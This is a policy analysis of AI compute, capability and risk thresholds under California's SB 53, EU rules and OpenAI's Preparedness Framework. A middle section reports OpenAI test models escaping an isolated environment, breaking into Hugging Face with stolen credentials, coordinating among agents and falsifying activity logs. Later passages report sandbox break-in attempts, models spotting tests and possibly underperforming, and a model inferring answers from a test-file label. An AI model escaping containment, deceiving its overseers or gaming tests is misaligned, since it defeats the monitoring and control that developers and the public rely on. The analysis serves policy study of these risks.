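Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a way to choose which models deserve a closer look. They think a threshold should alert regulators early to models that might cause large-scale harm and make sure that the companies building them spend enough on understanding the risks, but generally should not decide which safeguards a model finally needs. If a law requires safeguards above a certain amount of compute as a precaution, Heim and Koessler think a developer should be able to drop them once tests show they are unnecessary.

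A compute threshold is attractive as a filter because it can reduce the cost of safety testing. Suppose developers release 1,000 general-purpose models in a year, of which 20 are dangerous, and a thorough safety test costs $500,000. Testing every model would cost $500 million. If a compute threshold selects 50 models, including 16 of the dangerous ones, testing costs $25 million. The other 34 selected models are harmless, and their developers lose some time and money.

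The four dangerous models below the threshold are a more serious problem because nobody tests them. A second stage of testing can correct the filter's mistakes only for models above the threshold. Lawmakers who take the filter argument seriously should therefore prefer a low threshold with light initial duties to a high threshold with heavy ones.

Compute is a better first filter than the number of users because it is known earlier. Nobody knows how many users a model will have until after release. Compute also rises in proportion to what developers spend on it, so a high enough threshold exempts those with small budgets without the law having to define a small company.

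Heim and Koessler also value compute because outsiders can check it. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and it doesn't need to see the customer's code or data. These records are good enough to distinguish large differences in compute, but not small ones. If a developer uses 20,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, for 100 days, the chips could perform at most 1.7 × 10^26 operations. At 40 per cent of top speed the total would be 6.9 × 10^25, and at 60 per cent it would be just over 10^26. The cloud company might not know the true percentage, or how much of the work was experiments rather than the final run.

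Outsiders also have little practical way to check training compute in California. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish seven items with a new model, but training compute isn't one of them. The public first learned that most of the 2026 Claude models were below 10^26 from an Anthropic co-founder, who volunteered the information. The EU requires developers to record training compute in technical documentation, which the Commission can ask to see.

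Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold is hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute to stay below it usually gets a less capable model. But Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that some observers worry that SB 53 creates a "regulatory cliff" and rewards companies for staying just under its 10^26 threshold.

Whether a company would cut a training run to stay under a threshold depends on how far above it the run would be. Based on the average for the Llama families, cutting a run from 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to 9 × 10^25 would lower a model's capability by only 0.03 units on Ho and colleagues' index, which few customers would notice. Cutting it from 3 × 10^26 to 10^26 would lower it by about 0.18 units, roughly a sixth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A company competing for the lead is unlikely to give up that much to avoid publishing a safety framework,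 unless it can make up the loss with better methods or distillation.

### Objections to the filter

The best-known critique is *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab. Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and notes that many small models outperform much larger ones released a year or two earlier. She also found no convincing justification for the particular thresholds governments had chosen. No model then on the market had reached 10^26 FLOP, so the American order addressed risks from future models but not harm from existing ones.

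Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant problems but misjudges what the thresholds are for. The American order mostly required notification, testing and security. Europe's law requires more, but lets a developer contest the presumption. They argue that most rules on AI, such as those on discrimination or medical devices, shouldn't depend on training compute, so other laws should cover a small model that makes biased hiring decisions.

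This answers the complaint about existing harms better than the complaint about small models. Other laws may punish a criminal who uses an exempt model to break into a hospital's network, but they don't require anyone to test the model beforehand. Heim and Koessler expected efficiency improvements to weaken a threshold gradually. Reasoning training was a much faster change, raising o1's capability about as much as ten times the pre-training compute would have.

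Heim and Koessler were also too confident in recommending that regulators count only pre-training, since reasoning training now matters too much to leave out. The legislators who included later training made the better choice. Heim and Koessler's worry that regulators would have to keep remeasuring a model because many companies fine-tune it is still reasonable, but the Commission's one-third rule addresses it.

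*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is more favorable to compute thresholds than Hooker is, but recommends that policymakers combine compute with other measures for most purposes. It distinguishes thresholds based on the developer, such as revenue, from those based on a model's cost, properties or effects after release, and considers compute the most attractive measure of cost. SB 53 combines compute with revenue, but the revenue test only reduces the number of developers subject to the heavy duties. It can't bring in a dangerous model that took less than 10^26 operations to train, whereas Europe can designate such a model for regulation.

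Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a law with a compute threshold, in September 2024. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Critics quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) feared that it would come to cover routine models while missing smaller ones trained more efficiently. Newsom wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but much lighter duties.

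The lighter duties reduce the burden on developers covered by mistake, but they don't address the risk from models exempted by mistake. The Legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be needed.

### How many models the thresholds cover

A threshold that stays fixed while developers' budgets grow will cover more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast the totals by the end of 2028, with 90 per cent ranges:

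| Threshold | Models covered |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^25 FLOP | 103 to 306 in total |
| Fixed at 10^26 FLOP | 45 to 148 in total |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | about 14 to 16 new models a year |

The number of new models that exceed each fixed threshold grows every year. About the same number exceed the relative threshold each year, because it rises with the largest training run. If the largest run so far used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the relative threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

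Kumar and Manning's forecast looks reasonable so far. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. Maldonado cites projections in which Epoch expects about 30 notable models to have passed 10^26 FLOP by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Growth at a constant annual rate between those two figures would give about 56 models in 2028, which is within the forecast range. The first model to pass 10^26 FLOP was probably xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025.

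Any count for late 2026 depends heavily on guesswork, though, because companies rarely publish their training compute. Outsiders often estimate it from a developer's hardware and how well its models perform. Such estimates will be too high for an unusually efficient developer, and McCandlish's disclosure suggests that Anthropic may be one.

Maldonado argues for abandoning fixed thresholds because a rule meant for a handful of systems could soon cover hundreds. He somewhat overstates the burden, since several of the models come from the same developer, and under SB 53 one safety framework can cover all of a company's frontier models. A large total would also be a problem only if most of the added models were harmless. They may not be, because a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2028 should be much more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2025.

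Relative thresholds keep a regulator's workload steady, but they have two serious drawbacks. First, a rival may have finished a record training run in secret, so a developer can't be sure before training whether its own model will be covered. Second, the threshold rises even if the danger doesn't fall. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can help an attacker break into well-defended networks, and the threshold is a tenth of the largest run. If the largest run grows from 10^27 to 4 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises from 10^26 to 4 × 10^26, and new models with the same ability become exempt although defences are no better. Relative thresholds make sense for studying what is new at the frontier, but they are badly suited to controlling an ability that stays dangerous after many developers have it.

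### What the Hugging Face break-in showed

California's law had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to KQED, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. The models worked in an isolated environment whose only route outside was an internal service for fetching software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine through OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials, among other methods, to get into Hugging Face, apparently because they reasoned that it might hold the test's answers.

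Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it with its own test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board they could use to communicate, and that about 700 joined the attack. Some also falsified parts of their activity logs.

OpenAI didn't have to report any of this under SB 53. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He meant the definition of a critical safety incident, not the amount of compute. The definition covers four kinds of event:

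- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The break-in killed or injured nobody, which rules out the first and third. It also fell far short of a catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

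The fourth is less clear. It doesn't require injury, and agents that falsify their logs are at least arguably deceiving their developer. KQED attributes the gap partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations. But the bill excludes only deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so on a plain reading the exclusion might not apply. The state could still argue that the deception didn't show materially increased catastrophic risk, a phrase that leaves a lot of room for judgement. Either way, an unsure company could easily have persuaded itself that it had nothing to report.

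This failure therefore isn't good evidence against compute thresholds as such. SB 53 applies to models once training has started, so it could cover the unreleased model involved if its training compute exceeded 10^26 operations. A rule based on release or on the number of users would have missed that model. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That bill also used the 10^26 threshold, so any difference would have come from its broader duties.

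Fixing the definition of an incident still wouldn't be enough, because the bill requires developers to report only incidents involving frontier models and merely encourages them to report others. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their models reached other organisations' live systems without permission. If a model trained on 9 × 10^25 FLOP did the same, its developer wouldn't have to report it, even under a much broader definition of an incident. This could realistically happen, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

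The incident quickly changed the politics. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but by late August it was asking California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In November, the state published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report its Government Operations Agency prepared with outside experts.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations that would make the state rely much less on a single compute test. California would set baseline standards for all AI companies instead of letting each large developer write its own framework. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents and develop verified ways to shut down a model,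 and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency.

Standards for "all" companies, taken literally, would apply to developers far below 10^26 FLOP. The state would then need another way to keep a university project from facing the same tests as OpenAI. It might require very little of everyone and add duties when a model showed dangerous abilities. Developers below the compute threshold would then have to test for those abilities too, because the regulator would otherwise lack the evidence it needs to add duties.

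Legislators have started to respond. AB 1, introduced in December 2026, would build on SB 53. In *RTFB*, a detailed reading of the new bills, Mowshowitz (2026) expects something close to AB 1 to pass.

### The dispute over a federal threshold

A federal law could replace or add to these state rules, and Congress would have to choose a threshold for it. Maldonado reports that the draft Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal, uses California's 10^26. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. Its evidence comes largely from its own models, most of which a 10^26 threshold would exempt.

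David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover smaller firms, since the leading models are now near 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times as much.

Both sides can be right about the facts. Some leading developers may use close to 10^27 FLOP while Anthropic reaches similar capabilities with less than 10^26. A tenfold gap between comparable models wouldn't be surprising, given the 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found.

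The two sides are also trying to hold different things constant. If methods become three times as efficient each year while compute per training run grows fourfold, then after three years a capability that once needed 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the 2023 order, would need only about 3.7 × 10^24. A threshold meant to cover the same abilities would have to fall to that level. A threshold meant to stay equally close to the largest training runs would have to rise 64-fold, to 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP.

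| Purpose of the threshold | Level after three years |
|---|---|
| Cover the same abilities as in 2023 | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Keep the number fixed | 10^26 FLOP |
| Stay equally close to the largest runs | 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP |

The top figure is about 1,700 times the bottom one, and the gap grows twelvefold each year. Heim and Koessler foresaw that a threshold might have to be lowered as efficiency improves, or raised if evidence shows that the models it covers are fairly safe or if the burden on small developers grows.

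The Hugging Face break-in and the cyber tests of 2026 favour the lower figure. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 is about as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP using 2023 methods, the original American order would have covered a model of that ability. The estimate that efficiency triples each year is uncertain, but even if it only doubled, the equivalent would be 8 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly below the order's threshold. The 2026 tests give little reason to think that models this capable have become harmless.

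Sacks's concern about smaller firms is reasonable, because many start-ups can raise the roughly $7 million needed to pay for the computing in a 10^25 FLOP run. But lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP wouldn't increase the number of models covered as sharply as it would cut the cost of reaching the threshold. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, the lower threshold covers only about twice as many models by the end of 2028.

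The burden on those firms would depend on the duties. If Congress adopted California's structure and changed only the compute figure, a small firm above 10^25 would have to publish a brief report with each model, report critical incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. The safety framework and risk assessments would still be required only of firms with more than $500 million in revenue. The objection would be much stronger against a bill that required every developer above 10^25 to get government approval before releasing a model.

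The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP can matter less if a law covers only developers above a high enough size. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the Californian bill SB 27 would cap the share of computing a company may use for research, but only for developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The computing for such a model would cost $7 million, less than 1 per cent of that budget. Almost any developer that met the spending test would probably meet the compute test as well, so the compute test would exclude few additional developers.

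## Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Training compute can show which models to examine more closely, but someone must still decide which findings should make a company add safeguards or stop work. A capability threshold bases that decision on what the model can do, while a risk threshold bases it on how much harm people expect. Companies wrote the first capability thresholds for AI themselves. Koessler and colleagues noted that by 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies that tied dangerous capabilities to safeguards.

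### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

To set a capability threshold, a developer identifies a way that a model could cause severe harm and the ability that would make that harm possible. The developer chooses tests to serve as a proxy for that ability and, before running them, sets the level of performance that would require safeguards. It then gets the best performance it can out of the model and adds the safeguards if the model reaches that level.

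OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this method to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. To be covered, an ability must be measurable by tests and open a plausible route to severe harm that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to prevent once the process has begun. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars.

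Persuasion doesn't meet these criteria, and OpenAI removed it from the framework in 2025. Evidence that persuasiveness rises gradually, with no obvious point at which to set a threshold, makes that decision easier to defend. But persuasion can still cause harm, and OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation.

The *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing danger, and a model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of danger. For hacking, they look like this:

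| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the line | "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" | "exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Another way to cross it | Automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations | Devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal |
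| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model, and add safeguards before releasing it or using it widely inside the company | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

"Hardened" systems are ones whose owners have added strong protections. The exploits in the Critical definition are zero-days, which attack flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The model has to produce these exploits without human help.

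Neither capability threshold is defined by a number. OpenAI does set numerical "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests. A score above one of these suggests that a model may have crossed a capability threshold, and OpenAI can then order slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

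The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for hacking vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. It also points out that AI might help human hackers enormously before it automates their work, and that the word "automating" would not cover this help. The criticism of the High threshold is fair. The Critical threshold was less remote than it looked. Less than 17 months after publishing it, OpenAI concluded that a model had crossed it.

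Unlike compute thresholds, capability thresholds apply to a model no matter how its developer made it. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model it plans to release, as well as distilled models that are unexpectedly capable. A small distilled model with dangerous capabilities would therefore face the same tests as the model it was distilled from, as long as OpenAI noticed those capabilities.

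### Companies can move their own lines

A company that sets its own threshold can also change it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which the Center for AI Safety criticised that November. OpenAI's framework lets it reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards, as long as the reduction doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

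The reasoning behind such clauses has some merit, because if a dangerous model is already available to everyone, one company's restraint prevents less harm and may lose it customers. But several companies can reason this way at once, and Koessler and colleagues warn that each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, which makes these promises harder to abandon quietly. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. However, a company can still comply with its framework by writing an undemanding one.

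### How GPT-6 Astra reached Critical

OpenAI had some warning that its models were approaching these lines. GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could reach High. In February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High for hacking, and Astra followed within months:

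| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new security rules |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
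| 3 September | Released Astra, with tighter limits on its advanced hacking abilities |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company imposed stricter controls on Astra after a few days of test results and expert assessments, without waiting for proof that Astra was dangerous. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

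OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports, as part of the evidence for the final rating, that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra remembered some answers. On one problem, it failed to exploit the given flaw, then recalled and used a different known flaw.

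The company therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Experts then gave Astra two real targets, a browser and the core of an operating system, both widely used and well protected. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or direct its work. Astra could run up to 64 subordinate agents. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, though the experts later found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

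The outside evidence was more mixed. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, Astra exploited previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

A company in a hurry could have argued from this evidence that Astra was only High. One browser and one operating system are hardly "many" systems, and the findings of both the experts and Irregular depend on what counts as hardened. OpenAI chose the stricter rating, which was probably right given Astra's later success on AISI's Zero Energy range, but it relied more on cautious judgement than on a clear threshold.

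It is harder to judge whether the consequences matched the rating. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards for a Critical model, and the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was therefore working out the requirements for a Critical model in the same weeks that it was deciding whether Astra's safeguards were good enough.

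The delays and safeguards were real, though. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the inference compute of the work it covers. OpenAI also tested both models without cyber safeguards, giving them tempting chances to break into surrounding systems instead of solving the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted a break-in in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did.

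Most users also can't use Astra's full hacking ability. In OpenAI's tests of defensive security work, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests for a demonstration attack under its standard settings and 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. A capability threshold concerns an ability close to the one shown under Daybreak Blue, because someone who stole the model or got around its safeguards could have that ability too.

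### When tests underestimate a model

A model may score low on a capability test because it can't do the task, or only because the testers didn't find a way to make it succeed. Finding a way is called elicitation, and it can include better instructions, more time, more attempts, suitable tools and further training. OpenAI tests versions of its models that rarely refuse, using its strongest settings and tools, but it still treats each result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

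Refusals alone can determine whether a model appears to cross a threshold. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions about practical knowledge that researchers seldom write down. The answer experts most often give is correct for 48 of them (80 per cent). Astra answered 38 correctly (63 per cent), which looks well below the threshold. But it refused or avoided many questions, and when OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 54 (90 per cent). This deliberate overestimate makes sense for a safety decision because a determined user might get past the refusals.

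Time limits can also hide abilities. Astra first succeeded against the browser after 29 hours, so a 24-hour test would have recorded a failure. A regulator who wants comparable results from several companies therefore has to specify the inference budget and the tools. That budget should reflect what an attacker could afford, which may be far more than a routine test costs.

Results are also harder to interpret if a model identifies a situation as a possible test. AISI found in December 2026 that one leading model often did this. When a model may be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI's framework calls for either a testing method that overcomes this or a deliberately high estimate of the model's capabilities.

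Other mistakes can make a model look more capable than it is. OpenAI retired a test in which models predicted which proteins would bind to each other, partly because some versions of Astra had inferred from a label in the test files that each question had exactly one right answer. It has also retired its older hacking tests because models had come close to the maximum score. A company has to keep replacing its tests, and each replacement makes progress harder to track.

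Many of the cutoffs are educated guesses. OpenAI used four tests to check whether Astra had reached Critical in biology, and Astra fell short on all of them. It scored 0.40 on a test of predicting how mutations would change the function of a human protein, where the cutoff was 0.60. OpenAI set that cutoff after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledges that the choice was difficult. The gap is reassuring, but nobody has shown that a model scoring 0.60 would be dangerous or that one scoring 0.40 would not be.

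### Testing before and after training

The most common objection to capability thresholds is that a model can't be tested until it exists, so results arrive too late. This matters most for the Critical level, which requires safeguards during development. OpenAI was already using Astra internally when it found that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. Testing can also be dangerous, as OpenAI learned when models in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face.

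Developers can reduce this problem by testing unfinished versions during training. They can also extrapolate from earlier models and put safeguards in place before any test requires them, as OpenAI did when it began planning for every model to reach High. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safeguards that begin in the research stage, when models work in isolated environments. These measures don't help with an ability nobody thought to test for, so planned compute remains useful for deciding which training runs need strict security from the start.

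A safety margin deals with the time between tests. Instead of waiting until a model reaches the dangerous level, the developer acts at a lower score:

alert line = dangerous level − measurement error − expected gain before the next test

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60 per cent of a certain type of task, and the test contains 50 such tasks. A model with a true success rate of 60 per cent would score below about 49 per cent one time in twenty by chance, so the alert line should be 11 points lower to allow for measurement error. If better tools might raise the model's score by 10 points before the next test, the alert line should be lowered further, to 39 per cent. A test with 200 tasks would reduce the measurement error to about 6 points and allow an alert line of 44 per cent.

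The last term is the hardest to estimate. OpenAI's score on the hacking exercise rose by 49 points between August and November 2025, so at that pace a 10-point allowance would have lasted about three weeks. Tests at fixed dates could easily miss when a model crosses the threshold. It is safer to test whenever a model has received a set amount of further training or its developer adds important new tools.

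A wider margin puts safeguards on more models that don't need them. OpenAI accepts some risk of this in biology. It treats Astra as High because three of four tests scored above their cutoffs, while acknowledging that two of the three may have become too easy and that laboratory studies could later change the rating. That is reasonable when the company can relax the safeguards later. The margin should be wider still for a model whose weights a company plans to publish, since nobody can take them back if a later test shows a dangerous ability.

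### What a risk threshold adds

The harm a model could cause depends on attackers and defences as well as on its capabilities. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose using compute thresholds to select the models that need scrutiny, capability thresholds to trigger safeguards, and risk thresholds to set how much danger is acceptable.

They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A regulator or company chooses an acceptable level of risk, then identifies how a model's abilities could lead to harm. It can then work out what level of ability would make the risk too high, and which safeguards would reduce it to an acceptable level.

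A hypothetical example shows how this works. Suppose a regulator accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a model will cause a biological attack with more than 50 casualties. Analysts expect 20 groups a year to seek the model's help, and safeguards stop 18 of them. For the remaining two, the model may increase each group's chance of success by no more than 1 in 20,000, because:

2 × 1/20,000 = 1/10,000

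The developer would then set its capability threshold at the level of biological skill it expects to give that much help. If the safeguards stopped only 10 groups, the limit would fall to 1 in 100,000, and the developer would need stronger protection for a less capable model.

This approach lets a regulator compare the dangers of hacking and biology, which have no common scale of ability, in expected deaths or dollars, and avoid spending heavily on the smaller one. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to justify whatever risk its model poses after an expensive training run. Companies would also be free to look for cheaper ways to stay under the limit.

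### Why risk thresholds are hard to apply

Nobody knows the inputs to the calculation in that example. There may be 2 such groups or 200, which changes the permitted help a hundredfold. No practical experiment could detect an increase of 1 in 20,000. The laboratory trial with 153 novices couldn't even rule out that language models had doubled a small chance of success. Koessler and colleagues add that neither companies nor governments have all the information they need, because companies know more about their models and governments know more about attackers.

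The estimates are also easy to manipulate. A company that wants to release a model can choose optimistic assumptions and still produce a result that looks scientific. One proposed remedy is to have a different assessor judge each stage of an attack, so that no single person controls the estimate. Even then, honest disagreement about the stages can change the estimate a lot. If a biological attack has five stages, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, the whole attack has about a 3 per cent chance of success. At 70 per cent per stage, the chance rises to about 17 per cent.

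Setting a risk threshold also requires defining which harm counts. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit covering 12 months would suit companies' planning, but developing a biological weapon could take longer. They prefer to count the risk that a model *adds*, which requires a baseline. If the baseline includes dangerous models that rivals have already released, every later company can argue that its model adds little risk.

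AI regulators cannot simply copy a risk threshold from other industries, because limits vary widely. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, operators must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits that Koessler and colleagues found across industries and countries run from 1 in a million per year to 1 in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference among regulators with far better accident records than AI has.

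Koessler and colleagues conclude that estimates of risk should inform decisions about AI but not determine them. That still seems right in 2026. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred may be good enough to show that hacking deserves more attention than persuasion, but not to settle whether a company may release a particular model.

### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

California defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That definition is already part of a risk threshold. OpenAI sets a much higher bar for severe harm, at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under California's law but would be less severe than the harm OpenAI's framework is designed to prevent, although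 OpenAI says its other safeguards also address smaller harms.

These figures describe only how bad an event would be. A complete risk threshold also needs a probability, and leaving it out can give strange results. A 90 per cent chance of 60 deaths means 54 expected deaths, while a 1 per cent chance of 100,000 deaths means 1,000. A rule based only on severity treats both as catastrophic risks, and one that also requires near-certainty covers only the first, which has fewer expected deaths.

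The single-incident test also does not cover damage spread across many smaller attacks. If criminals used AI to extort $1 million from each of 2,000 companies, they would do $2 billion of damage, but no single attack would come close to the threshold. Much of the AI-assisted crime that Britain's cyber agency described in 2026 consisted of familiar types of attack carried out in greater numbers.

A draft federal bill from Anthropic, which leaked in October 2026, would give the same figures much greater legal weight. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above those levels. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case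 in federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft bill could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. The court deciding whether to block a model would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, which might lead them to compete by offering the easiest audits. The draft would also override several state safety laws without letting the department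 set stronger standards later.

Anthropic's public defence has been brief. Its head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", promised to revise it, and suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints. A better argument for the court test is that blocking a model can interrupt the work of millions of people, and an administration could use the power to punish a company it dislikes. Hashim himself describes Anthropic as the target of a capricious executive branch. He also credits the draft with good rules on company security and on models that escape containment.

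A court could protect against abuse by reviewing whether the government had acted honestly and on reasonable evidence, without demanding proof that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would instead make the power to block a model depend on an estimate of risk, the part of the evidence that Koessler and colleagues consider least reliable.

The Astra case shows how much the standard of proof matters. On 7 August, OpenAI knew only that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of hacking ability, but under its own framework that was enough to justify pausing some work and tightening security. The same evidence would probably not have persuaded a court that a billion-dollar attack was imminent, because it concerned what the model could do, not what anyone was about to do with it. A capability threshold lets a company or regulator act earlier, while there is still time to add safeguards.

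## Regulating by developer size, research compute or several tests at once

Compute and capability thresholds apply to individual models. A regulator could instead apply its rules to every company above a certain size, whatever models it makes. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) recommend this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

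American regulators already approve drugs one at a time, because a drug changes little after it leaves the factory. They apply many rules to a bank as a whole, because bad management can make a safe product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because developers keep changing their models and one failure can spread through the company. For example, a model with goals its developer never intended might help train its successors. The comparison is weaker for a developer that publishes its models' weights, because it cannot later change the copies other people hold.

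### What a size test catches

Some risks don't depend on any one model's training compute. An employee might sabotage a company's safety systems, or a foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm and build powerful models of its own. Other risks come from combining models. One model might be a capable autonomous agent with no knowledge of biological weapons, while another has that knowledge but little ability to act on it. A company that combined them could create a danger that tests of either model alone would miss. Hundreds of small models working together raise the same problem, since each could fall below a compute threshold.

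A test based on developer size also avoids some awkward definitions. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update models, so a law that requires a report for each new model has to define "new". A law that applies to developers could instead require reports at regular intervals and before any major decision likely to increase capability.

Deciding what to count as training compute becomes harder as AI does more of the research. Suppose a company uses a model above the threshold to invent a better design, then uses that design to train a model below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether any of the larger model's compute counts toward the smaller model's total. A spending test avoids this question because the law covers the company either way.

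Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn against using dangerous capabilities to decide whom a law covers, because a developer could then avoid coverage by not testing for them. Capability thresholds can still trigger safeguards at companies that the law already requires to run the tests.

Research spending is a better measure of size than revenue for this purpose because a well-funded laboratory may have few sales. It also reflects much more of a developer's work than a single training run does. Caputo (2025) points out that very large training runs let governments focus on the few companies that conduct them, an advantage that weakens if developers stop scaling up pre-training. Total research spending would still identify most of those companies.

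### What a size test misses

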